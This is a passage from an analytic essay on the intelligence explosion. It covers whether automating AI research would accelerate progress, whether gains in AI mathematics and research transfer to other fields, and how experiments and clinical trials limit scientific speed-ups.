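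The need for large training runs could be harder to avoid. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only up to a limit set by the compute available for training, after which further discoveries make no difference until the company has more processors. They note that companies may have favoured algorithms of this kind because they expected compute to keep growing, so a company with a fixed supply might find other improvements.

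### Data and the tasks left to people

Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet data to grow too slowly after 2028 to sustain even the present rate of progress. Companies have reduced this problem in mathematics and programming with reinforcement learning, which also suits AI research because results are quick to check. Cunningham and colleagues think better filtering of pretraining text is probably a one-time gain, but that AI might take over much of the work of making new practice tasks. Data therefore seems to be a weaker limit on AI research than on fields with slower results.

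The equation for *r* also assumes that AI does all the research, but companies will probably automate some tasks much sooner than others. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models research in which people always keep some tasks, though their share shrinks as software improves. As in Jones's model of a research budget, those remaining tasks limit how much AI can increase research effort. Under Tadepalli's central assumption about how much tasks depend on one another, if AI could do half the tasks, unlimited AI labour would raise research effort to about 6 times what people could supply alone. If AI could do nine tenths of them, it would raise research effort to about 370 times that level.

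An explosion in this model requires two kinds of progress at once. AI must become more capable, so that it takes over more tasks and raises the ceiling, and more efficient, which supplies the labour needed to approach the ceiling. The rate of return on each must be above 1. Tadepalli estimates the return on capability at 3.45 (95 per cent interval 0.60 to 8.22), based partly on METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete. The estimated return on efficiency is 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52). An explosion occurred in 49 per cent of simulations.

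That figure is close to even odds, and it doesn't account for a possible shortage of compute for experiments or training. The simulations are mainly useful for identifying which measurement matters most. Efficiency was the tighter limit in 80 per cent of them. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest.

Even if one feedback loop is too weak to sustain itself, several might sustain each other. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), by Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek, studies networks in which progress in one area speeds up others. Chan and colleagues report its finding that automating both software and hardware research fast enough could in principle cause explosive growth, despite tasks that resist automation.

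Their test uses a table of how strongly growth in each thing, such as software or the stock of chips, speeds up growth in every other. Progress accelerates if the table's dominant eigenvalue, which measures how strongly the whole network amplifies itself, is above 1. In a simplified case that Cunningham and colleagues derive, the strengths of the loops add up. If the software loop had a strength of 0.6, and the loops in which AI revenue pays for more chips and data had a combined strength of 0.5, the total would be 1.1 and progress would accelerate, although the loops that involve chips are much slower.

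AI might also improve only part of the software. If training a model involved two processes that each used half the compute, and AI made one of them need almost no compute, efficiency would roughly double and then stop rising until somebody improved the other. Cunningham and colleagues think such "growth spurts" are likely, because AI will probably help most where checking results takes few resources. A few months of rapid acceleration would therefore be weak evidence that the acceleration would last.

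### Training runs and work that must happen in order

In Chan and colleagues' worked example, the ninth doubling of software quality takes about two weeks, while a frontier training run takes three months or more. A company could keep improving one model after its main training, or use better software to shorten training, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, treats this delay as the main influence on what an explosion would look like. Ord calls the time for one cycle of the feedback loop the "generation time". In an example from the 1980s, computers do the research that makes computers faster. If the first doubling in speed takes two years, the next takes one year, the next six months, and so on, speed becomes infinite after four years. The equation for *r* also fits infinitely many doublings into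 a finite time, which would be about 19 months with the numbers in the worked example.

Progress can become infinite in a finite time only if each round of improvement gets shorter without limit. If every round takes at least a week, for example, only a finite number fit into any period, so progress stays finite however much each round achieves. Ord thinks some minimum length is very likely. An agent can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but such changes affect only a small part of what makes AI good at research, and their benefits would probably run out quickly. Improving pretraining takes months, and developing a new method of making chips can take decades.

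Ord therefore finds it plausible that growth would speed up as AI replaced human delays, settle at a fast but steady percentage rate, and finally level off. This makes a literal singularity less likely. But even at a steady rate, a loop that doubled software quality every month would multiply it by about 4,000 in a year.

If *λ* were 1.40, a thousandfold increase in the workforce would immediately make progress about 16,000 times as fast, so a year's progress would take roughly half an hour. No laboratory could work like that, because some experiments depend on the results of others. In *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D* (July 2026), the economist Philip Trammell proposes a different equation in which, as Ho and Whitfill describe it, the current quality of the software limits how much extra researchers can add at one time, however many there are. This equation is more realistic but harder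 to estimate from existing data. Until somebody estimates it, forecasts that begin with millions of automated researchers rely on the equation with *λ*, far outside the range in which economists have tested it.

### How near present systems are

Cunningham and colleagues ask how much more productive research would have to become, for each step in AI capability, before progress could keep accelerating without more people or compute from outside. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined benchmark score that METR also used at Anthropic. Their condition has three parts:

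return to research × research gained per index point × index points gained from better algorithms > 1

They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They set the last part at 6.5, so making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient adds 6.5 points. For research to keep speeding itself up, the middle part, which is the increase in research effort per point, must then be more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 per cent. At that threshold, tripling efficiency adds about seven points, which roughly triples research effort, just enough to triple efficiency again.

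To estimate the actual gain per point, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Studies from the time of the earlier model had not clearly shown that AI helped programmers. If Anthropic's staff were right in their later estimate that AI made them four times as productive, the gain averaged about 9 per cent per point, well short of the 15 per cent threshold. But Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising, and Chan and colleagues judge that newer systems are likely approaching the threshold.

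The threshold is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate in which algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research inputs still only tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent, and AI would already have passed it. But inputs may also be growing faster than they assume, which would push the threshold back up. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. In a July note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The calculation therefore helps organise the evidence, but it is poor support for a claim that AI is still some way short of the threshold.

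### What AI researchers expect

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on interviews with 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere, conducted in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but technical doubts about explosive growth came up in sixteen interviews. Compute came up as a limit in eleven interviews and data in five. Fifteen participants distinguished between carrying out research and having good ideas, and often expected ideas to be harder to automate.

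Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path through gradual improvement, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Company researchers had seen the recent progress at first hand, but people who expect rapid progress are also more likely to join such companies, and the companies need to impress investors. Academics worked in a culture that rewards criticism, and one participant said that academics who raised such scenarios risked being taken for crackpots. The sample was not random, and only 25 of the 182 people invited accepted. The interviews show where informed people disagree, but they are weak evidence of how many researchers hold each view. They also took place before the acceleration at Anthropic.

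### What the companies could publish

The most valuable missing number is probably how fast efficiency has grown recently, meaning how much less compute a company needs each year to train or run a model of a given ability. Existing estimates differ by a factor of ten. Tadepalli calculates that knowing this rate would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24 per cent for all the other inputs together. Outsiders can't calculate the rate well, because companies have published little about the compute behind their models since 2024.

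Cunningham and colleagues also want to know how companies divide research spending between people, experiments and automated researchers. There are no public figures for spending on automated researchers, so outsiders can't tell how fast total research effort is growing. Ord wants companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning. Records of which advances AI produced by itself would help show which tasks still depend on people.

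Spending data alone may not show whether thought can replace experiments, since companies change their staff and compute at the same time. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and seeing how much they discover, and testing whether methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones. Only a few companies could afford tests at the largest scale. Cunningham and colleagues propose the much cheaper alternative of asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If managers expected doubling researchers alone to achieve nearly as much as doubling both, a shortage of compute would be a much weaker objection to an explosion.

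## Whether skill at AI research carries over to other subjects

A feedback loop in AI research would matter much less to chemists, generals and factory managers if the systems it produced were good only at AI research. Coding and data analysis clearly carry over to other sciences. It is less clear whether skill at AI research carries over to subjects such as strategy, diplomacy and medicine, which depend on knowledge and judgement that an AI company has less reason to teach its systems. Whether automated researchers would improve AI in those subjects depends partly on which stage of training they improve.

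### Two ways to make a model better

Pretraining tends to help in every subject at once. A model has to pick up some chemistry, law or tactics to predict the next token in a chemistry paper, a treaty or a field manual, and one training run covers them all. A method that lets a model learn more from each page should help in any subject with enough text. But the pretraining loss is an average, so researchers cannot tell from a lower loss which abilities improved. Nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss, as the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked in a comment quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase.

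Reinforcement learning works in fewer subjects, because it needs tasks that a developer can score many thousands of times. A program can score arithmetic and code but not a negotiating strategy. Human experts could grade the strategy, but they are slower, and models used as graders are easier to fool. Practice on checkable tasks might still teach general habits, such as splitting a problem into steps or going back after a mistake.

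Comparing OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 roughly separates these mechanisms, because the two had about the same pretraining loss. Their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index differ by 22 points, slightly more than the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Almost all of the 22-point gap probably came from reinforcement learning and from letting the model reason for longer before it answered. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that GPT-4.5 and the much later GPT-5.5 also had similar pretraining losses.

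A large rise in the index therefore does not require better pretraining. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) cautions that the index is concentrated in programming and mathematics, the subjects that reinforcement learning suits best. The 22 points could mean that the model was better at everything, or that it was much better at those two subjects and little changed in others.

### What practice in mathematics does for other subjects

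Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared more than 20 smaller, publicly downloadable reasoning models on mathematics, science questions, coding, planning and following instructions. Most models that excelled at mathematics did not carry their gains over to the other tasks.

The training method affected whether skill in mathematics carried over to other subjects. Huan and colleagues trained one 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics alone in two different ways. Learning to imitate written solutions often made the model lose general abilities. It improved in other subjects as well when it wrote its own solutions and reinforcement learning rewarded the correct ones. Imitation changed the model's internal workings and its choice of words far more than reinforcement learning did.

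Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) found limits to how far training in one area improves performance in others in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*. They assembled 92,000 checkable problems in six areas and trained models on different combinations. Performance in mathematics, programming and science improved readily even when the training problems came from another area. Performance on logic puzzles, predicting a program's output, and answering questions about tables improved much only when models were trained on those tasks. The first three areas are common in pretraining text, while the other three are rare.

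One reading is that reinforcement learning brings out abilities that pretraining supplied but cannot make up for what pretraining left out. If so, a system trained mainly on code might help a good deal in a field with a huge public literature, such as pharmacology, and less in one whose knowledge is held in classified files or by experienced machinists. This is an extrapolation, because all six areas have automatic checks, so the experiments did not test strategy or persuasion, and the models were far smaller than those at the frontier.

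### The mathematics of 2026

The best evidence of wide gains at the frontier comes from mathematics. In May 2026 an OpenAI model settled a well-known conjecture in geometry, the unit distance conjecture. In September another solved the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. It was the second of the seven Millennium Prize Problems to be solved, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. OpenAI released hundreds more results in October, most of them from a single prompt. Three proofs since then come from different branches of mathematics and involved different amounts of human help.

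The most famous example is the Riemann hypothesis, an unproven conjecture from 1859. It is the claim that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from a well-understood set, lie on a single line. The zeros govern how the prime numbers are spread out. If the hypothesis is true, the number of primes below *x* never differs from a standard estimate by much more than √*x*. An unreleased version of Claude tried to prove it in the summer and failed, but in the attempt it raised the share of zeros known to lie on the line from at least 41.6 per cent to at least 67.2 per cent, as Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes.

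Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced the full proof on 20 November after months of work with Claude. In an account quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says that two ideas had worked well together in a simplified setting, and that he steered the search towards the corresponding setting for the real problem. From there, he says, Claude "far outpaced" him. According to *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on AI and mathematics, this result, unlike other recent ones, seems to have needed the expertise of its human guide.

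The proof consists of 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers confirmed the proof within a day. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two separate tools confirmed that the proof's conclusion was the standard statement of the hypothesis, which experts had already vetted, and several independently written checkers accepted the proof.

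People seem to have contributed less to the proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) published on 6 November. The conjecture is about when quantum computers can be exponentially faster than ordinary ones. Suppose a quantum computer answers a yes-or-no question about a random string of bits after reading the string *T* times. Its probability of answering yes is a polynomial in the bits, of degree at most 2*T*. The theorem guarantees that if the value of such a polynomial varies appreciably, at least one bit has a substantial influence on it. Influence means the change in the value when the bit flips, squared and averaged over all inputs. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives an example with four bits:

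*f*(*x*) = 0.1 + 0.5*x*₄ + 0.2*x*₁*x*₂ + 0.1*x*₃

Flipping bit 4 always changes the value by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Bits 1 and 2 each have an influence of 0.02, and bit 3 has an influence of 0.01. An ordinary computer can imitate the quantum one by repeatedly reading the most influential remaining bit until the probability hardly varies. The number of bits it must read grows only as a fixed power of *T*. So on most random inputs, a quantum computer has no exponential advantage in answering yes-or-no questions.

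PSI's research system, which ran a non-public Anthropic model, produced a complete proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture on the third day of a run. PSI's staff built the system and led the project, but PSI credits the system with finding the proof. The proof checker Lean accepted the proof, and specialists from Stanford and MIT have understood it and written an exposition. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) says he does not know how much PSI's own software added to what the model could do by itself.

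On 2 December Anthropic settled the invariant subspace problem. In a complex space with a finite number of dimensions (at least two), every linear transformation maps some line through the origin into itself. The problem asks whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space, which extends ordinary geometry to infinitely many dimensions, maps some closed subspace into itself, other than the zero subspace and the whole space. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026) reports that an internal Anthropic model found a counterexample, showing that the answer is no, and that the company published it in a five-page paper signed by Claude. Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

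Skill at only one kind of problem could hardly have produced all three proofs. A number theorist cited in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) says the Riemann argument alone draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. Progress was also much faster than well-informed people expected. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that a panel of highly accurate forecasters had put the chance of another Millennium problem being solved by the end of the year at 10 per cent. OpenAI also says it has limited its work on mathematical research to focus on self-improvement, so some of the gain in mathematics may come from general improvements to its models.

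All the same, these gains are within mathematics, where developers can train models on endless checkable problems. Even there, AI has been less reliable at explaining proofs to people, which Lean does not check. OpenAI's October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a statement about which problems stay hard even if an approximate answer will do. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) recounts that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had spent years trying to prove the conjecture, found the paper unclear and full of references to earlier work with no explanation of their purpose. Written versions of the Riemann proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. Other mathematicians found that the Lean proof released with OpenAI's Navier-Stokes result did not correspond to the written one. Specialists did manage to follow the Aaronson-Ambainis proof, so present systems can produce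 a readable proof, but less dependably than a correct one.

### From mathematics to AI research

In his essay of 13 November, Dwarkesh Patel treats AI's progress in mathematics as a preview of what will happen to AI research. In 2023, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 one solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a Millennium problem, in 88 hours. Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or opening up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved the Navier-Stokes problem without being able to do either.

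Patel then argues that the missing ability matters less in AI research. Mathematicians care about most conjectures because trying to prove them may lead to new ideas, such as group theory. AI companies mainly want to know whether a training method works, and can use one that nobody understands. Working through a long list of possible improvements would therefore help them far more than working through a long list of conjectures helps mathematicians. Patel also thinks that much progress in AI comes from persistence and from combining ideas in neighbouring areas, both strengths of current systems. His example is the transformer, which the AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks people could have invented in 2015, two years earlier than they did.

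The comparison is persuasive for research tasks with a clear goal and a quick test, but a proof checker gives a much better signal than most experiments do. Suppose a system has 500 ideas for proving a theorem and five of them work. The proof checker Lean will accept those five and reject the rest. Now suppose the system has 500 ideas for improving a model, of which five are good, and 5 per cent of the bad ideas pass a test in small training runs. Even if all five good ideas pass, about 25 bad ones will pass with them. The company will need repeated or larger runs to tell them apart, which could reduce the number of mistakes but would take up scarce processors.

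The transformer brings large gains only in large training runs, so a small test in 2015 might not have revealed its importance. An AI system would have needed either good judgement about what to scale up or enough processors to scale up many candidates.

Patel's argument therefore gives good reason to expect AI to take over much of AI research quickly, which fits METR's findings at Anthropic. It gives less reason to expect AI to take over all of it as quickly. AI's progress in mathematics is little evidence that it will match the best experts in every field by 2030, because mathematical work can be checked quickly and practice problems are plentiful.

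Yudkowsky draws a similar boundary. In a comment Mowshowitz quotes, he expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to work for "anything you can definitely test", including improvements to AI itself. Many valuable things can't be definitely tested, and some take too long to judge for the result to be used as a score in a training run. Patel's summary of his June conversation with Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, includes the point that it can take a century to find out whether a conceptual breakthrough was a good one.

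### Where the gains have been uneven

Mathematics also hides unreliability, because one correct proof is enough however many attempts failed before it, while in most other work the failures matter. Google researchers tested 18 models on *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026), a set of 544 questions that people find easy. The best five models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try, but averaged 86 per cent when they had to be right consistently, over repeated tries and close variants of the same question.

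A gap of that size could matter a great deal in long tasks. If a job required 20 simple judgements in a row, and a model had an independent 97 per cent chance of getting each one right, the model would make at least one mistake in nearly half of its attempts. An agent writing software can often catch such a mistake by running the program, but one advising a hospital or a military staff may get no warning until somebody has acted on the advice.

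Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers. Longer reasoning helped far less with images than with text, so this is a case of a gain that did not carry over. Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that some model had already got wrong, so models probably fail more often on it than on easy questions in general. The exam is better evidence of which kinds of failure persist in otherwise very strong models.

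In April 2026 Epoch AI checked whether the pace of AI progress was uneven by fitting eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI ability and testing how well each curve predicted later results. Progress had sped up on three of them: the capabilities index, METR's estimate of how long a task AI can complete, and an index built from mathematics tests. Two straight lines described these three best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, with a sudden jump between them and the second line two to three times as steep.

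The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted the data best. This is surprising because models in WeirdML write machine-learning programs for unusual data, which is closer to AI research than solving olympiad problems is, and the answers can be scored automatically. Epoch AI suggests that the difference may arise because models get only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers have not focused on training for those conditions. If so, reinforcement learning helps with a task only when the answers are quick to check and the task resembles what the model practised. But there was only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a real acceleration.

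### Why one index cannot settle the question

A single score cannot show whether gains are spread evenly, because the method assumes that ability has only one dimension. For its mathematics index, Epoch AI models the chance that a model answers a question correctly as

*P* = σ(*a*(*θ* − *b*))

Here *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the difficulty of the question, and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. When *a* is 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50 per cent chance of answering correctly, and a model whose ability is one unit higher has a 73 per cent chance. The capabilities index applies the same idea to whole benchmarks. It gives each model the single value of *θ* that best fits all its results, so it can't show that a model is excellent at algebra but poor at reading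 diagrams.

Suppose an index gives equal weight to ten tests, eight in mathematics and programming and two in law and history. One new model gains ten points on each of the first eight and nothing on the others. Another gains eight points on all ten. Both rise eight points on the index, although only the second has improved at law. The choice of tests adds to the problem. Once every leading model passes a test, the test no longer helps to rank them, so researchers replace it with one that does. This is easiest in subjects where answers are simple to mark.

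Separate scores for law, chemistry, history and strategy would show much more about whether skill at AI research carries over, especially if developers had not trained their models on similar questions. But such scores require reliable marking, and answers in these subjects are hard to mark, which also makes the subjects hard to teach by reinforcement learning. AI may therefore improve more slowly in the subjects where its progress is hardest to measure.

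## Whether experimental science can keep pace

Even if thinking became abundant and inexpensive, experiments such as battery tests would still take time. By Amdahl's law, the share of each project spent waiting for results would therefore limit how much faster a field could progress.

### Where the time goes

A research project starts with a question, then moves through designing a test, running the experiment, analyzing the results, checking that they hold up, and putting them to use. A computer can carry out every step of some projects but only a few steps of others. The table compares developing a faster algorithm with developing a new drug, using rough typical durations.

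| Step | A faster algorithm | A new drug |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Digital | Digital, if the biology of the disease is understood |
| Design | Digital: minutes | Digital for the molecule, which chemists must then make |
| Experiment | Digital: seconds to hours to run the program | Physical: several years of tests in cells and animals |
| Analysis | Digital: seconds | Digital: days or weeks |
| Validation | Digital: hours or days on new inputs | Physical: six or seven years of trials in people |
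| Use | Digital: days for a software update | Physical: about a year of regulatory review, then manufacture |

A drug usually takes 10 to 15 years to get from discovery to approval, and longer if the biology is still unclear. The trade publication R&D World reports that turning the biology of GLP-1, a gut hormone, into the drugs Ozempic and Wegovy took more than three decades. It also quotes an Anthropic executive's claim that Claude can now "run the work" of life-science research and development. Even if that is true of every digital step, most of the 10 to 15 years could remain.

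Most of the work in chip design is digital, because engineers can test a circuit in simulation for months before anybody makes one. But a factory then needs roughly three months or more to turn the finished design into chips, and a mistake that the simulation missed can require another round of manufacturing.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, works only on problems whose solutions a program can score. A person supplies a working program and an evaluator, a second program that scores it. Google's Gemini models propose changes to the code, the evaluator scores each new version, and the best versions become starting points for further changes. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 requires. It also found a rule for assigning jobs to machines that recovers an average of 0.7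 per cent of Google's computing capacity.

AlphaEvolve's most relevant result for AI research was to make one of the operations used in training Gemini 23 per cent faster, which cut total training time by 1 per cent. Such work had taken engineers weeks and now took days. The savings are small partly because skilled people had already spent years improving the same systems. The main limitation, according to *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov et al., 2025), is that the system needs an automatic evaluator, which rules out problems that require manual experiments.

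### More researchers for the same progress

Even where research involves no waiting, progress takes more and more people. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compares research effort with results across a range of industries, products and firms. Its best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the transistor density of computer chips about every two years. Keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. According to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), progress per researcher fell by about 6.8 per cent a year, so it halved roughly every ten years.

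Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects that this should surprise nobody. After 25 doublings, chips were about 32 million times as dense as at the start, so the next doubling was a far larger step than the first. This is a fair criticism of the word "harder", but it doesn't change the forecast, because continuing the doublings still requires the extra researchers. The blog Nintil, discussing a later study, points out that the pattern also occurs outside the United States.

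Automation could supply those researchers. Chan and colleagues calculate that after full automation, even today's pace of efficiency improvements would enlarge the AI research workforce a hundredfold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. Suppose that chip research received a hundredfold increase all at once and then kept its staff at the new level. Suppose also that each year's worth of ordinary progress makes the next 6.8 per cent harder, as in the past. After *t* years, progress measured in years at the old pace would be

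ln(1 + 100 × 0.068 × *t*) ÷ 0.068

The first year would produce about 30 years of progress, and the first ten years about 62. After 15 years, progress would return to its original pace, even with a hundred times the staff.

The figure for the first year depends heavily on how much researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work. If a hundred times as many researchers would get only ten times as much done, then the growing workforce of the past contributed less than its size would imply, and ideas must have become harder to find at only half the rate. With both changes, the first year brings about 9 years of progress and the first ten years bring about 44. A very large workforce could therefore offset several decades of rising difficulty on either assumption.

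Neither calculation includes time spent waiting. Thirty years of progress is 15 doublings, and chipmakers have had to develop and debug new manufacturing processes to sustain them. A hundred times as many researchers could plan that work in parallel, but they could not get 15 successive generations of chips through a factory in a year.

### Searching data that already exists

AI could speed up parts of biology immediately, because the field has a large stock of measurements that nobody has fully examined. The DANDI Archive, a public collection, holds more than 1,000 neuroscience datasets. Researchers have made limited use of such collections because each dataset takes a long time to understand, according to The Transmitter's *Mass-produced science is coming. What happens to scientists?* AI seems well suited to this work. In Anthropic's tests, described in *Evaluating Claude's bioinformatics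 research capabilities with BioMysteryBench* (2026), its models matched human experts at analysing biological data and solved some problems that a panel of experts could not.

Anthropic used the same approach to look for new enzymes. It formed a biology group with its own laboratory in the spring of 2026, and on 23 September it announced the group's first finding in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026). Agents running on Claude searched DNA databases for unusual systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. They identified about 3,500 candidates and narrowed them to 20, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026). One of these, from viruses that infect bacteria, has a series of DNA repeats beside it. Biologists first noticed CRISPR, now used to edit genes, as an unusual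 series of repeats in bacterial DNA.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026), citing the company's technical paper, reports that the search took 949 agent sessions, 215.6 million tokens and 21.5 hours. Using Epoch AI's figure of about 240,000 tokens for a person's day of thinking, that is about 900 days of work. Using GPT-5's rate of token use on software tasks, it is between 27 and 270 days. The agents ran the search without human intervention and finished by writing reports. People then did all the laboratory work and directed the further analysis, for which Claude wrote and ran the code.

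In early October, nobody knew what the system does. Anthropic had not even shown that the enzyme is active, according to its paper. Earlier studies had already identified the enzyme, so the claim of discovery depends on the pattern around it.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disputes that claim too. He said in a New York Times article, republished by The Irish Times, that the Copenhagen team had studied the same enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than a year. The team had not published its findings but had shared some of them with Claude while using it to write code and draft papers. Mestre worried that Anthropic had used this information to train later models. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published work on the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts, and that its molecular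 biology team has no access to them.

*Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reports that Mestre called Anthropic's result "essentially the same finding". Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. No published evidence settles the matter. If Mestre is right about the guidance, the 21.5 hours leave out some of the human thought behind the result. But if Anthropic's account is accurate, a general-purpose model took less than a day to pick out a pattern that specialists had thought worth years of study.

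On either account, the slow experimental work was still to come. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), the biologist Lucas Harrington argued in a widely shared post that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does. Biologists took 20 years to show by experiment that the CRISPR repeats help bacteria resist viruses, though few people studied them for most of that time. An AI system that detected the repeats and kept investigating them might have saved many of those years without making any experiment faster.

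When agents can run many more analyses, they also make more mistakes, because some false ideas pass a statistical test by chance, just as some bad training methods pass small training runs. The Transmitter suggests letting agents explore one public dataset and then testing their conclusions on data the organisers have kept private. At the usual significance threshold, only about one in twenty of the false results would pass again. But somebody has to collect the private data, and it becomes less useful as a check each time agents learn how their ideas did on it. Judgement could also help, though one of three scientists The Scientist interviewed about Anthropic's research tool thought AI had not yet fully learned to doubt its data as scientists do.

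### When AI chooses the experiments

In August 2026 Anthropic tested Claude on designing binders, a task that ends in the laboratory. Binders are small proteins that attach tightly to a chosen target, which is how many drugs work. According to *Claude accelerates protein design*, Anthropic gave two of its models 15 targets, including two from recent competitions so that the models could not rely on recorded successes. The models had up to 48 hours and 12,500 hours of processor time, equivalent to about 260 chips running for two days. Claude chose where on each target the binder should attach, ran existing design programs and screened the results.

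Adaptyv, a company with an automated laboratory, then made and tested the proteins. Claude produced working binders for 14 of the 15 targets, and between 22 and 35 per cent of its designs attached, compared with a usual rate of 10 to 15 per cent. People had written the design programs and, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests*, a prompt of roughly 16,000 words that set out a procedure.

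The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* notes that designing a binder from scratch has historically taken months per target. Laboratory testing still takes weeks. If design used to take three months and testing takes four weeks, cutting design to two days makes the whole cycle about four times as fast. Making design instantaneous would then save only another two days. The higher success rate also means that a laboratory that needs one working binder can expect to test three or four designs instead of eight.

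A laboratory can also send its results back to the model, which then chooses the next experiments. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks did this in *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (February 2026). Cell-free synthesis makes proteins in a mixture of machinery taken from cells, and its cost depends on how dozens of ingredients interact. GPT-5 proposed mixtures, Ginkgo's robots prepared and measured them, and the model used the measurements to plan the next round. In six rounds, they tested more than 36,000 mixtures and cut the cost of making one test protein by 40 per cent compared with the previous best method. People still prepared and loaded the materials and improved the procedures.

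It is hard to say how much of the 40 per cent came from the model's choices, since 36,000 tests would probably find something useful even if a simpler program chose them. One way to find out would be to give an ordinary optimisation program the same robots and number of tests. The study's reactions were also unusually quick, finishing within about a day, so several rounds fit into a few months. If each round had required watching mice for two years, six rounds would have taken twelve years even with more robots. Automated laboratories remove the time people spend handling samples and let many tests run side by side, so they help most in fields where a single test is short.

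### Why clinical trials take years

Trials in people are slow for several reasons, and AI could do something about some of them. One is the number of patients. A trial compares people who receive a drug with people who do not, and a small benefit is easy to mistake for chance. A standard rule of thumb gives the number of patients for each group:

patients per group ≈ 16 × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *d*²

Here *p* is the share of patients who suffer the event the drug is meant to prevent, averaged across the two groups, and *d* is the difference in that share between them. Suppose 20 per cent of untreated patients have a heart attack within three years. A trial of a drug that lowers this to 18 per cent needs about 6,200 patients in each group. If the drug lowers it to 10 per cent, the trial needs about 200 in each group.

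Better drugs would therefore save hospitals from recruiting thousands of people, which supports Amodei's view that trials are long largely because most drugs barely work. But researchers would still have to follow the 400 patients in the smaller trial for three years to see who has a heart attack. Doctors can sometimes measure something that changes sooner, such as cholesterol. However, researchers must first show that the early measurement predicts the later illness, which usually takes long trials of its own.

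The COVID vaccine trials finished quickly partly because the illness was so common. Pfizer and BioNTech's main trial had about 44,000 participants, and its final result was based on 170 cases, 162 of them among people who had received a placebo. Those cases occurred in less than four months. A trial of an equally effective drug for preventing Alzheimer's disease would take years, because the disease develops slowly.

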